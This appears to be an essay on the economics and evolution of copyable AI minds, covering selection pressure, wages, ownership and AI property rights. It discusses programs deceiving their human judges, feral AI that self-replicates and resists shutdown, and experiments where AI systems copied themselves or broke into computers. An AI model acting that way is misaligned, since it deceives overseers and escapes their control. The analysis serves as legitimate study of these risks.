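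For high fitness to benefit people, the computing power must also go to useful programs. Harris considers a case where people judge the programs, and a program can gain fitness by being capable or by deceiving its judges. If the two kinds of gain add up and evolve independently, selection raises both as far as possible. He suggests replacing human judgement with objective tests, such as performance on a set computing task. Programs might still learn to exploit the tests, but they would gain nothing from fooling people.

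This seems good advice where such tests exist, but they are hard to devise for much paid work. A client can count the pages of a contract, but may not discover for years whether it protects her. Objective measurement also does not remove the problem in Ely and Szentes's model, where buyers use a mechanical count but small deviations get past it because the machines make their own copies. In Harris's model, by contrast, people fully control how much each program multiplies, at least as long as they control the computers.

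Harris's programs do not communicate, form alliances, borrow each other's code or change their designs in response to what people do, though all of these could matter in a competitive economy. The results are most useful as a warning against assuming that selection must produce better machines.

### Domesticated and feral AI

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that competition between companies already subjects AI to natural selection. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, set out his reasoning and reply to it. AI systems differ, some spread more than others, and new systems inherit features from old ones. Hendrycks says this is enough for natural selection, which usually produces selfish creatures. He expects companies and governments to adopt whichever AI agents beat their rivals, and he thinks these agents will tend to deceive, seek power and follow weak moral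 rules.

Boudry and Friederich answer that dogs meet the same conditions. Dogs vary, inherit traits and differ in how many offspring they have, yet breeders have made many of them gentle and obedient. A dog that attacks people usually has no further offspring, because its owner has it killed or keeps it from breeding. On this view, the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Developers and customers now decide which AI systems to copy, so selection should favour the traits they want. Those traits may still be dangerous, since an army may want lethal machines, just as some breeders want fighting dogs.

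Competition can also reward safety. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying has become much safer even though airlines compete for passengers, partly because of regulation and partly because passengers avoid airlines with bad records. A security failure that allowed the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped bankrupt Pan Am. They concede that engineers understand AI much less well than aircraft. But people also bred plants and animals for centuries without knowing how inheritance worked, though the potatoes they bred were sometimes poisonous.

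Airline passengers can recognise a crash, but customers may not notice a machine's small bias towards copying itself. This makes Ely and Szentes's model the best counterexample to the comparison with domestication. The people in the model buy only what benefits them and control the electricity, but they still end up with machines that are useless to them. The model is compatible with the domestication argument, however, because the software determines how many copies are made. By Boudry and Friederich's own test, people have only partly domesticated such machines. Caplan's docile emulations would be fully domesticated, since their owners decide which to copy, and Hanson's free emulations would not be domesticated at all.

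Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about AI systems that "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computers and money. They would expect such systems, after many generations, to fight for survival and resist being switched off. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes Tierra, a computer experiment that shows how easily this can start. Its programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and some evolved into parasites that exploited others.

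How close AI is to that situation is more disputed. In *Evolvable AI*, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry) distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. In passages that Boudry quotes, they argue that the comparison with breeding is too comforting, because making AI more intelligent may make it harder to control, unlike breeding cows to give more milk. They add that when anyone can download and modify a model, many users shape what spreads.

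Boudry replies that selection by many separate people is still breeding, and gives the example of medieval crops, which thousands of separate farmers produced. He adds that having many buyers with different tastes makes it less likely that all AI will evolve in one direction, and that chess programs play far better than people without being any harder to control. The chess example is weak, because a chess program has no information about its operators and no way to influence them. The point about many buyers is stronger, but it has the same gap as the argument about passengers, since buyers can select only for traits they can detect.

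Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar objection in *Reply to Boudry* (2026). As AI systems become more complex, breeders can judge them only by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve, but the experiments show that current systems can already take the step that separates domesticated AI from feral AI.

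Boudry thinks that some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, through accident or malice. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI hunting down feral AI. Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect control selects for systems that are harder to control, as antibiotics have selected for resistant bacteria. Both views are plausible, and the outcome probably depends on how much computing power feral systems could obtain. A program that has to hide on stolen machines is at a large disadvantage against one whose owner pays for a data centre. That disadvantage disappears if feral systems can earn money and rent computers openly, as Hanson's emulations do.

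### Agents that bid for work

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, tested what kind of behaviour succeeds in an artificial labour market. It works like a website for freelancers. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve a skill. Clients cannot see an agent's skill, only its price and a public reputation based on past work. They score each bid as

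score = reputation^0.6 · (budget / price)^0.4

and some random variation is added to represent clients' individual tastes. An agent that bids half the budget can therefore beat a rival that asks for all of it, unless the rival's reputation is about 60 percent higher.

The main comparison tested eight language models and two simple fixed strategies over 100 rounds. Each round had 16 jobs, and an agent could take up to three. The table shows four of the models and one of the fixed strategies.

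| Agent | Market share | Average winning bid, as share of budget | Rounds spent training | Reputation, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | 55% | 2.9% | 3.34 |
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 74% | 1.9% | 2.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 73% | 13.0% | 3.36 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7% | 86% | 0% | 2.68 |
| Fixed "specialist" strategy | 7.1% | 91% | 20.8% | 2.82 |

The most successful agent undercut everyone else. GPT-5 came second with a below-average reputation, while Gemini had the best reputation of the eight models but came fifth. The agents that did the best work did not necessarily win the most work, even though clients gave reputation more weight than price.

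In the markets Chiu and colleagues tested, the rules changed what succeeded. When agents could see the previous round's winning prices, winning bids fell from an average of 71 percent of the budget to 61 percent, and the agents usually trained less. When pay depended on the quality of the work, clients' average benefit rose from 0.31 to 0.66 on the study's scale. Both effects appeared in every version of the market. This supports Boudry and Friederich's view that the results of competition depend on what buyers reward.

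Chiu and colleagues also looked at what happens when one agent can do many jobs at once, as copies of a single mind could. In simulations with agents that acted at random, this gave the best-known agents a much larger share of the work. Having more types of job reduced this concentration. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and close to 1 when one agent has nearly everything, fell from 0.70 with one type of job to 0.24 with 64. This fits Hanson's view that varied work limits how much a single template can do.

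The experiment is weak evidence of how far wages would fall. The agents pay nothing for their computers, so there is no hardware rent for prices to fall towards. The number of agents is fixed, and a successful agent cannot use its earnings to make copies of itself. Prices fell because rivals undercut each other, whereas in Hanson's argument they fall mainly because new workers keep arriving.

The simulation also cannot show whether markets favour useful minds or minds that are good at multiplying. Reputation in it depends on the actual quality of the work and agents cannot manipulate it, so the deception in Harris's model cannot succeed. Nor does any agent build machines or train a successor. Researchers could test the question more directly by letting agents spend their earnings on altered copies of themselves and giving clients only an unreliable measure of quality. If Ely and Szentes are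 right, agents in such a market would gradually spend more on copying and deliver less to their clients, with no single change large enough for a client to notice.

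## Who receives the income, and whether copying can be limited without a central authority

The agents in that experiment could not spend what they earned. In a real economy someone would spend that income, but the wage alone does not determine who. A digital mind that earns $50 an hour may keep nearly all of it or nothing, depending on whether it has an owner or a lender.

### Owned, indebted and free minds

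Suppose a copy's hardware rents for 2 dollars an hour. Creating and training the copy costs an investor 100,000 dollars, including interest, or 5 dollars for each of the first 20,000 hours it works. If the law treats the copy as property, the investor owns it and collects everything it earns. If the law treats it as a person, the investor can lend it the money and collect 5 dollars an hour for those 20,000 hours. A copy can start without debt if its original pays for it as a gift. The table shows where the wage goes after the hardware rent.

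| Hourly wage | Owner of a mind receives | Lender to a free mind receives | Indebted mind keeps | Mind without debt keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $48 | $5 | $43 | $48 |
| $12 | $10 | $5 | $5 | $10 |
| $7 | $5 | $5 | $0 | $5 |
| $4 | $2 | $2 | $0 | $2 |

While wages are high, owning minds pays much better than lending to them. At a wage of 7 dollars, the returns are equal because the wage just covers the cost of creating and running another copy. The returns can also be about equal at a higher wage if more copies want loans than investors will finance. Lenders could then demand nearly all of the wage above the hardware rent, although Hanson's contract lawyer would still insist on keeping 12 dollars.

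A mind that borrows is in a different position from one that is owned, even when the investor's position is the same. The borrower can change employers or refuse a job, and after 20,000 hours it has cleared its debt and keeps 5 dollars of a 7-dollar wage. An owned mind never gets to keep that income, and its owner can sell, copy or delete it. The borrower's freedom is worth less if the wage falls to 4 dollars, because it then cannot pay what it owes, and a lender who is allowed to repossess its computer can end its life much as an owner could.

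Hanson suggested in 1994 that lenders could refuse credit to any copy whose relatives had deliberately defaulted, or lend to a whole family of copies at once. Theft is another risk, because a family may earn its income from skills that every member has, and one stolen copy could ruin the rest. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, think the law might have to limit even a free copy's right to sell the valuable knowledge it contains, so that investors still have a reason to pay for training.

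### How people could grow rich while wages collapse

The investors in the table could be ordinary people. Hanson's advice to spread one's savings widely depends on this, and on enough of the copies' wages going to repay their loans.

The next table applies the rates of his 1998 growth model to a household that earns 50,000 dollars a year from work. Wages halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 35 percent a year. Capital grows at a continuous rate of 45 percent a year and interest is 47 percent, so a household that wants to keep its share of the economy can spend only 2 percent of its savings each year.

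| Savings at the start | Yearly spending at the start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $8,800 | $1,600 |
| $10,000 | $50,200 | $10,700 | $19,600 |
| $100,000 | $52,000 | $27,800 | $182,000 |

Even the household with 100,000 dollars lives on less than half its original income in the fourth year. Unlike the household without savings, it could spend more of its savings to get through that period, but it would then own a smaller share of the economy later.

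Hanson's remedy for people who own little was to let them exchange part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. At 6 percent interest, thirty years of wages at $50,000 a year are worth about $690,000 today. Once buyers expect wages to halve every two years, they will pay only about $120,000. To get the higher price, people would have to sell before the danger became obvious, when few would see a reason to. Hanson conceded that many might fail to diversify and later demand that politicians fix their mistake.

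In a 2006 email debate with Hanson, the bioethicist James Hughes objected that most people have little confidence they would benefit from such a boom. He asked Hanson to consider the billions who live on a few dollars a day, and preferred a guaranteed income to relying on shares.

Humans must also be able to keep what they own. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars, revolutions and expropriations happen as often as in the past, but on digital timescales, a human would have to live through an implausible number of them. For example, if a society ran a thousand times faster than ours and had one upheaval per century of its own time, we would see one about every five weeks, or 500 in fifty years. To have a 90 percent chance of keeping their property throughout, humans would need a 99.98 percent chance of keeping it each time.

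Hanson again replies that shared courts and banks would protect human property. In 1994 he added that violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he warned against segregating emulations or taxing them especially heavily. Integration probably helps more against revolt from within than against attack from outside. Bostrom and Shulman note that a conqueror who replaces a digital population and leaves the computers intact gains its output, whereas massacring a human population destroys its output.

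The number of heirs matters little while wealth doubles every 18 months, but it matters once growth stops. If total income is then fixed and every couple has four children, income per head halves each generation and falls to about a thousandth of its original level after ten. A person who uploads and divides her wealth among her copies could reduce wealth per head by the same factor in an afternoon. An upload who resisted copying could, as Hanson noted, become effectively immortal and so need no heirs.

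### Four ways to keep the wage at 12 dollars

Governments could also try to limit the fall in wages. In the earlier example with flat hardware costs, copying continues until there are 625 workers for each original one and the wage is 2 dollars an hour. To keep the wage at 12 dollars, a government could tax each copy 10 dollars for every hour it works, set a minimum wage of 12 dollars, or issue permits for only 16 copies per original worker. Each measure results in about 17 workers for each original one, and total output grows about fourfold instead of 25-fold.

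These measures differ in who receives the 10-dollar difference between the hardware rent and the wage. A tax gives it to the government, and a quota gives it to whoever holds the permits. A minimum wage is meant to give it to the worker, but if the mind is owned, its owner receives the money instead, and a free mind may have had to promise it to a lender to exist. So a minimum wage protects digital workers only if the law also limits ownership and debt.

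A fourth measure would require anyone who makes a copy to provide for it in advance. Shulman and Bostrom compare it to a bond that governments might demand from parents if people could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes. The effect on wages depends on the size of the endowment. At 5 percent interest, a fund of about 350,000 dollars pays a hardware rent of 2 dollars an hour forever. If the wage is also 2 dollars an hour, a copy that works around the clock can give all of it to the investor who set up the fund, and she earns the usual 5 percent. An endowment of this size keeps copies off public support but leaves wages where they were.

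If the fund had to provide 12 dollars an hour, it would need about 2.1 million dollars, and investors would stop making copies once the wage fell to that level. A law that barred copies from repaying their makers would be even stricter, because only people who wanted copies for reasons other than profit would make any.

Some protections are much cheaper. Hughes suggested requiring every upload to spend at least 30 percent of its computing time on itself. That would raise the hardware cost of an hour's work from $2 to $2.86 and directly improve the lives of the workers who exist.

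A tax on copies is a poor way to support humans. In the example, the tax raises the most revenue at a rate of 2 dollars an hour, where it brings in about 310 dollars an hour for each original worker but halves total output. Without the tax, owners of land and other fixed inputs would receive 1,250 dollars an hour for each original worker. A government could raise as much money by taking a quarter of that income, without preventing any copies.

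Such a tax on copies may also be unfair. Hanson noted in 1994 that, counted per copy, it takes money from the poor and gives it to the relatively rich. When Hughes said he wanted money to go from rich to poor, Hanson asked whom he meant by each. A copy may be one of the poorest workers while its clan is enormously rich. Humans would have far higher incomes than copies but need far more to survive, and minds that a quota keeps from being created have nothing. Hughes had no settled answer about clans, but he wondered whether a legislature might need one chamber for personalities and another for bodies.

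### A guaranteed income

Shulman and Bostrom warn that fast copying could exhaust any fund that pays everyone equally. If all the recipients are copies that double in number every month, there are 4,096 times as many after a year. If the fund grows by 45 percent in that time, the payment per head falls by a factor of more than 2,800, so a payment of 30,000 dollars a year becomes less than 11 dollars.

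The payment could collapse with little warning. Suppose the fund starts with eight billion humans and one million copies, and the number of copies doubles every month. After a year the payment is still about 28,800 dollars because the copies remain a minority, but after two years it is 30 dollars.

The number of claimants can grow this fast more easily than the number of workers can. By Hanson's figures, an emulation slowed to a millionth of human speed needs less than 2 cents' worth of processing a year. It also needs memory, but if each copy received 30,000 dollars, people would make such copies just to collect the money.

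At the slower pace of Hanson's growth model, the payment would halve every two years, as would the price of computers. A digital mind could still rent the same amount of computer time, but a human could buy less food every year.

Paying according to need doesn't protect humans either. Shulman and Bostrom observe that the same money might buy a year of life for a digital mind or a day for a human, so digital minds would get most of it. Paying only humans would keep the fund solvent but discriminate against minds that may have an equal moral claim. For elections, they suggest that anyone who makes copies might have to share her vote with the copies. The same rule could work for income. Each original would share its payment with its copies, so copying would not raise the fund's cost.

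### Ten thousand hidden workers

Any rule that makes legal copies expensive also rewards people who hide illegal ones. In the debate with Hughes, Hanson imagined an upload called John Smith who needs 10,000 workers. Hardware costs 1 dollar a year per worker, but the legal wage is 100 dollars. If he obeys the law, he pays a million dollars a year in wages. If he secretly runs 10,000 copies of himself, he pays 10,000 dollars plus the cost of concealment, and the copies would not complain. To catch him, inspectors would have to check every computer that could run an upload efficiently, or know how many workers each product requires.

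For this reason Hanson found it hard to imagine a government raising wages to more than ten times their unregulated level. The tenfold figure is a guess, but John Smith's incentive does grow with the wage. He has about a hundredth as much to gain from a rule that doubles the wage as from one that raises it a hundredfold.

Hughes replied that people already evade taxes and labour laws, and that the remedy is better enforcement. He pointed out that catching every speeding driver would take far more police, but trackers in cars could do it cheaply. Voters would then have to decide how much surveillance they wanted. Digital inspectors that forget what they see, like those in Shulman's treaty scheme, could make searches of private computers less intrusive. Bostrom and Shulman add that cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

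Inspectors could also use electricity consumption to look for hidden minds. At 20 watts each, 10,000 minds would use 200 kilowatts, which a factory could pass off as ordinary consumption. A billion would use 20 gigawatts, about the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. A government could therefore probably prevent mass evasion on its own territory, though smaller numbers of hidden copies might still undercut legal workers in some trades.

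### Whether strict countries can survive lax ones

John Smith could also move his copies abroad. Hanson concluded that high legal wages would require global governance to prevent "free wage zones" anywhere. This was one of the few points on which Hughes agreed with him.

Digital workers are unusually easy to move, because a clan can send itself over a network and sell its work back to customers at home. A country that keeps digital minds out would also fall behind quickly. In Hanson's model, the economy grows at a continuous rate of 4.3 percent a year without them and 45 percent with them. At those rates, an equally large neighbour that allowed them would have an economy nearly 60 times as large after ten years. Bostrom and Shulman think rivals may be more likely to race for growth than to attack immediately, because a country that has far outgrown the others can coerce them easily. Most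 of the resources for such growth are in space, where existing borders and property rights offer no stable framework.

Hanson expected national bans only to delay uploads, and thought the delay would make matters worse. Computers would be cheaper by the time copying began, so the change would be more sudden, and the first few uploads could fill almost every kind of job before others had a chance.

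Milder rules do much less harm to a country's economy. Long-run growth in Hanson's model depends on how strongly output responds to each input and on how fast computers get cheaper. A tax that adds a fixed percentage to the cost of running a mind changes neither. A country with such a tax ends up with a smaller economy than its rivals but grows as fast as they do, whereas one with a fixed number of permits falls further behind every year. Copies and their owners may still leave to avoid the tax, so rivalry between countries is another reason to tax land instead, which cannot move.

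Control of chips could make stricter limits possible for a time. Few firms make the most advanced chips and memory, and most of the resulting computing power goes to the United States, so a handful of governments could decide where most digital minds run. An agreement among them would fall well short of the singleton that Bostrom thinks necessary, but the agreement would weaken as software improved. If the computing needed per mind keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a fixed stock of chips can run 243 times as many minds after five years.

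Treaties might last longer if machines enforced them. Bostrom and Shulman describe "treaty bots", AI systems that two distrustful countries build together to judge whether either has broken an agreement. If one country is less skilled, it could design the bot and let the other inspect it, which lowers the risk of a hidden flaw that only the more skilled country can find. This fails if the less skilled country cannot build a capable bot. Bostrom and Shulman are also less sure that AI would help countries reach agreements in the first place. A group of copies spread over several countries might also survive action by any single government.

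Self-interest could lead governments to set some limits on copying without a treaty. Two governments that both tax copies can each gain by undercutting the other, like Shulman's two clans. But a government that allows unlimited copying also lowers its own citizens' wages, drains its welfare fund and may expose itself to a coup by machines. Governments therefore have reason to restrain copying at home even if their neighbours do not, provided they can tax or block work that copies do abroad.

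Competing countries therefore seem able to keep moderate taxes and endowment rules, but they almost certainly could not keep a legal wage set at a hundred times the cost of hardware.

### AI systems that own property

Current law generally treats AI systems as tools or products, so all their earnings go to their owners. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose letting advanced AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations can. They argue that this would make war between humans and AI less likely.

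In their model, humans and an AI each decide whether to attack. A side that attacks while the other holds back gets 5,000, and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000, and if neither does, each gets 3,000. Attacking is the better choice whatever the other side does, so both attack. Enforceable contracts allow a long series of small trades, each worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have seized. Peace is then a stable outcome, but so is mutual attack.

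Salib and Goldstein leave out impatience and say that including it would generally just require more trades, but more trades are not always enough. If each trade is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 in total. The argument works only if the parties are patient or the value of trade grows quickly.

Humans must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein, like Noah Smith, think humans will have something to sell as long as AI systems are short of computer chips and not of energy, which people also need to live. They hope that a powerful AI would end any energy shortage, for instance by developing fusion. But if minds multiply until heat or sunlight sets the limit, the shortage would eventually return.

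Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to reproduce, because copies could soon outnumber humans and act together. Their proposal therefore depends on a limit to copying, which it does not provide.

Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a short version of an article by Salib and Goldstein, argues for AI rights on economic grounds. Workers who cannot keep what they earn have little reason to work hard or invent things, and their owners may keep them from the jobs where they would be most useful. The essay cites research finding that the abolition of serfdom raised Russia's industrial output by 39 to 86 percent. This is strong evidence about people, but it applies to digital minds only if they too hold back effort, and Hanson and Caplan disagree about whether they would.

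AI companies could still recover their costs by taking a share of their creations' earnings, much like the lender in the first table. At a wage of 50 dollars, a 10 percent share would bring in the necessary 5 dollars. At a wage of 7 dollars, the share would have to be 71 percent, which would leave the mind only enough to pay its hardware rent.

The essay accepts that free AI systems might consume half of all resources, but argues that faster growth would eventually make up for this. If freedom added one percentage point to yearly growth, the economy would take about 70 years to become twice as large as it would otherwise have been. If it added five points, this would take 14 years. However, if AI systems saved more than people, their share of resources would rise above half.

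A reader of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a LessWrong post about the law article, raised this objection, asking whether capable AI systems would soon own everything. The reply was that much depends on whether humans keep an advantage in producing some goods. That addresses wages but not ownership. In Korinek's model, humans die out when machines own all the land, even though human work still has some value. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) warns that AI systems that own wealth would be a new class of economic actor whose interests may conflict with human welfare. It adds that an AI managing someone else's property can easily end up controlling it, and would let AI systems do little more than limited spending on a person's behalf.

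Others start from the interests of the AI. *AI welfare vs. AI rights* argues that future AI systems will resemble adult humans, whose well-being depends heavily on the freedom to choose work, earn income and own property. Bostrom and Shulman would require the consent of any AI able to give it, but they don't think consent is enough, because one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into a huge exploited underclass whose members had all consented.

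*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving each AI inalienable ownership of its software and the computing power it needs to exist. Lenders could not repossess a borrower's computer, so investors would finance fewer copies. In practice, the right would work like an endowment rule.

Copies may also need property of their own if they are to be held legally responsible. Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to hold AI agents to account. The law could register each agent to a human who answers for it, or make the agent a legal person with assets that a court can seize. A mind whose wage only just covers its hardware has no assets to seize, so the second approach would work only if someone gave each new copy some property when it was created.
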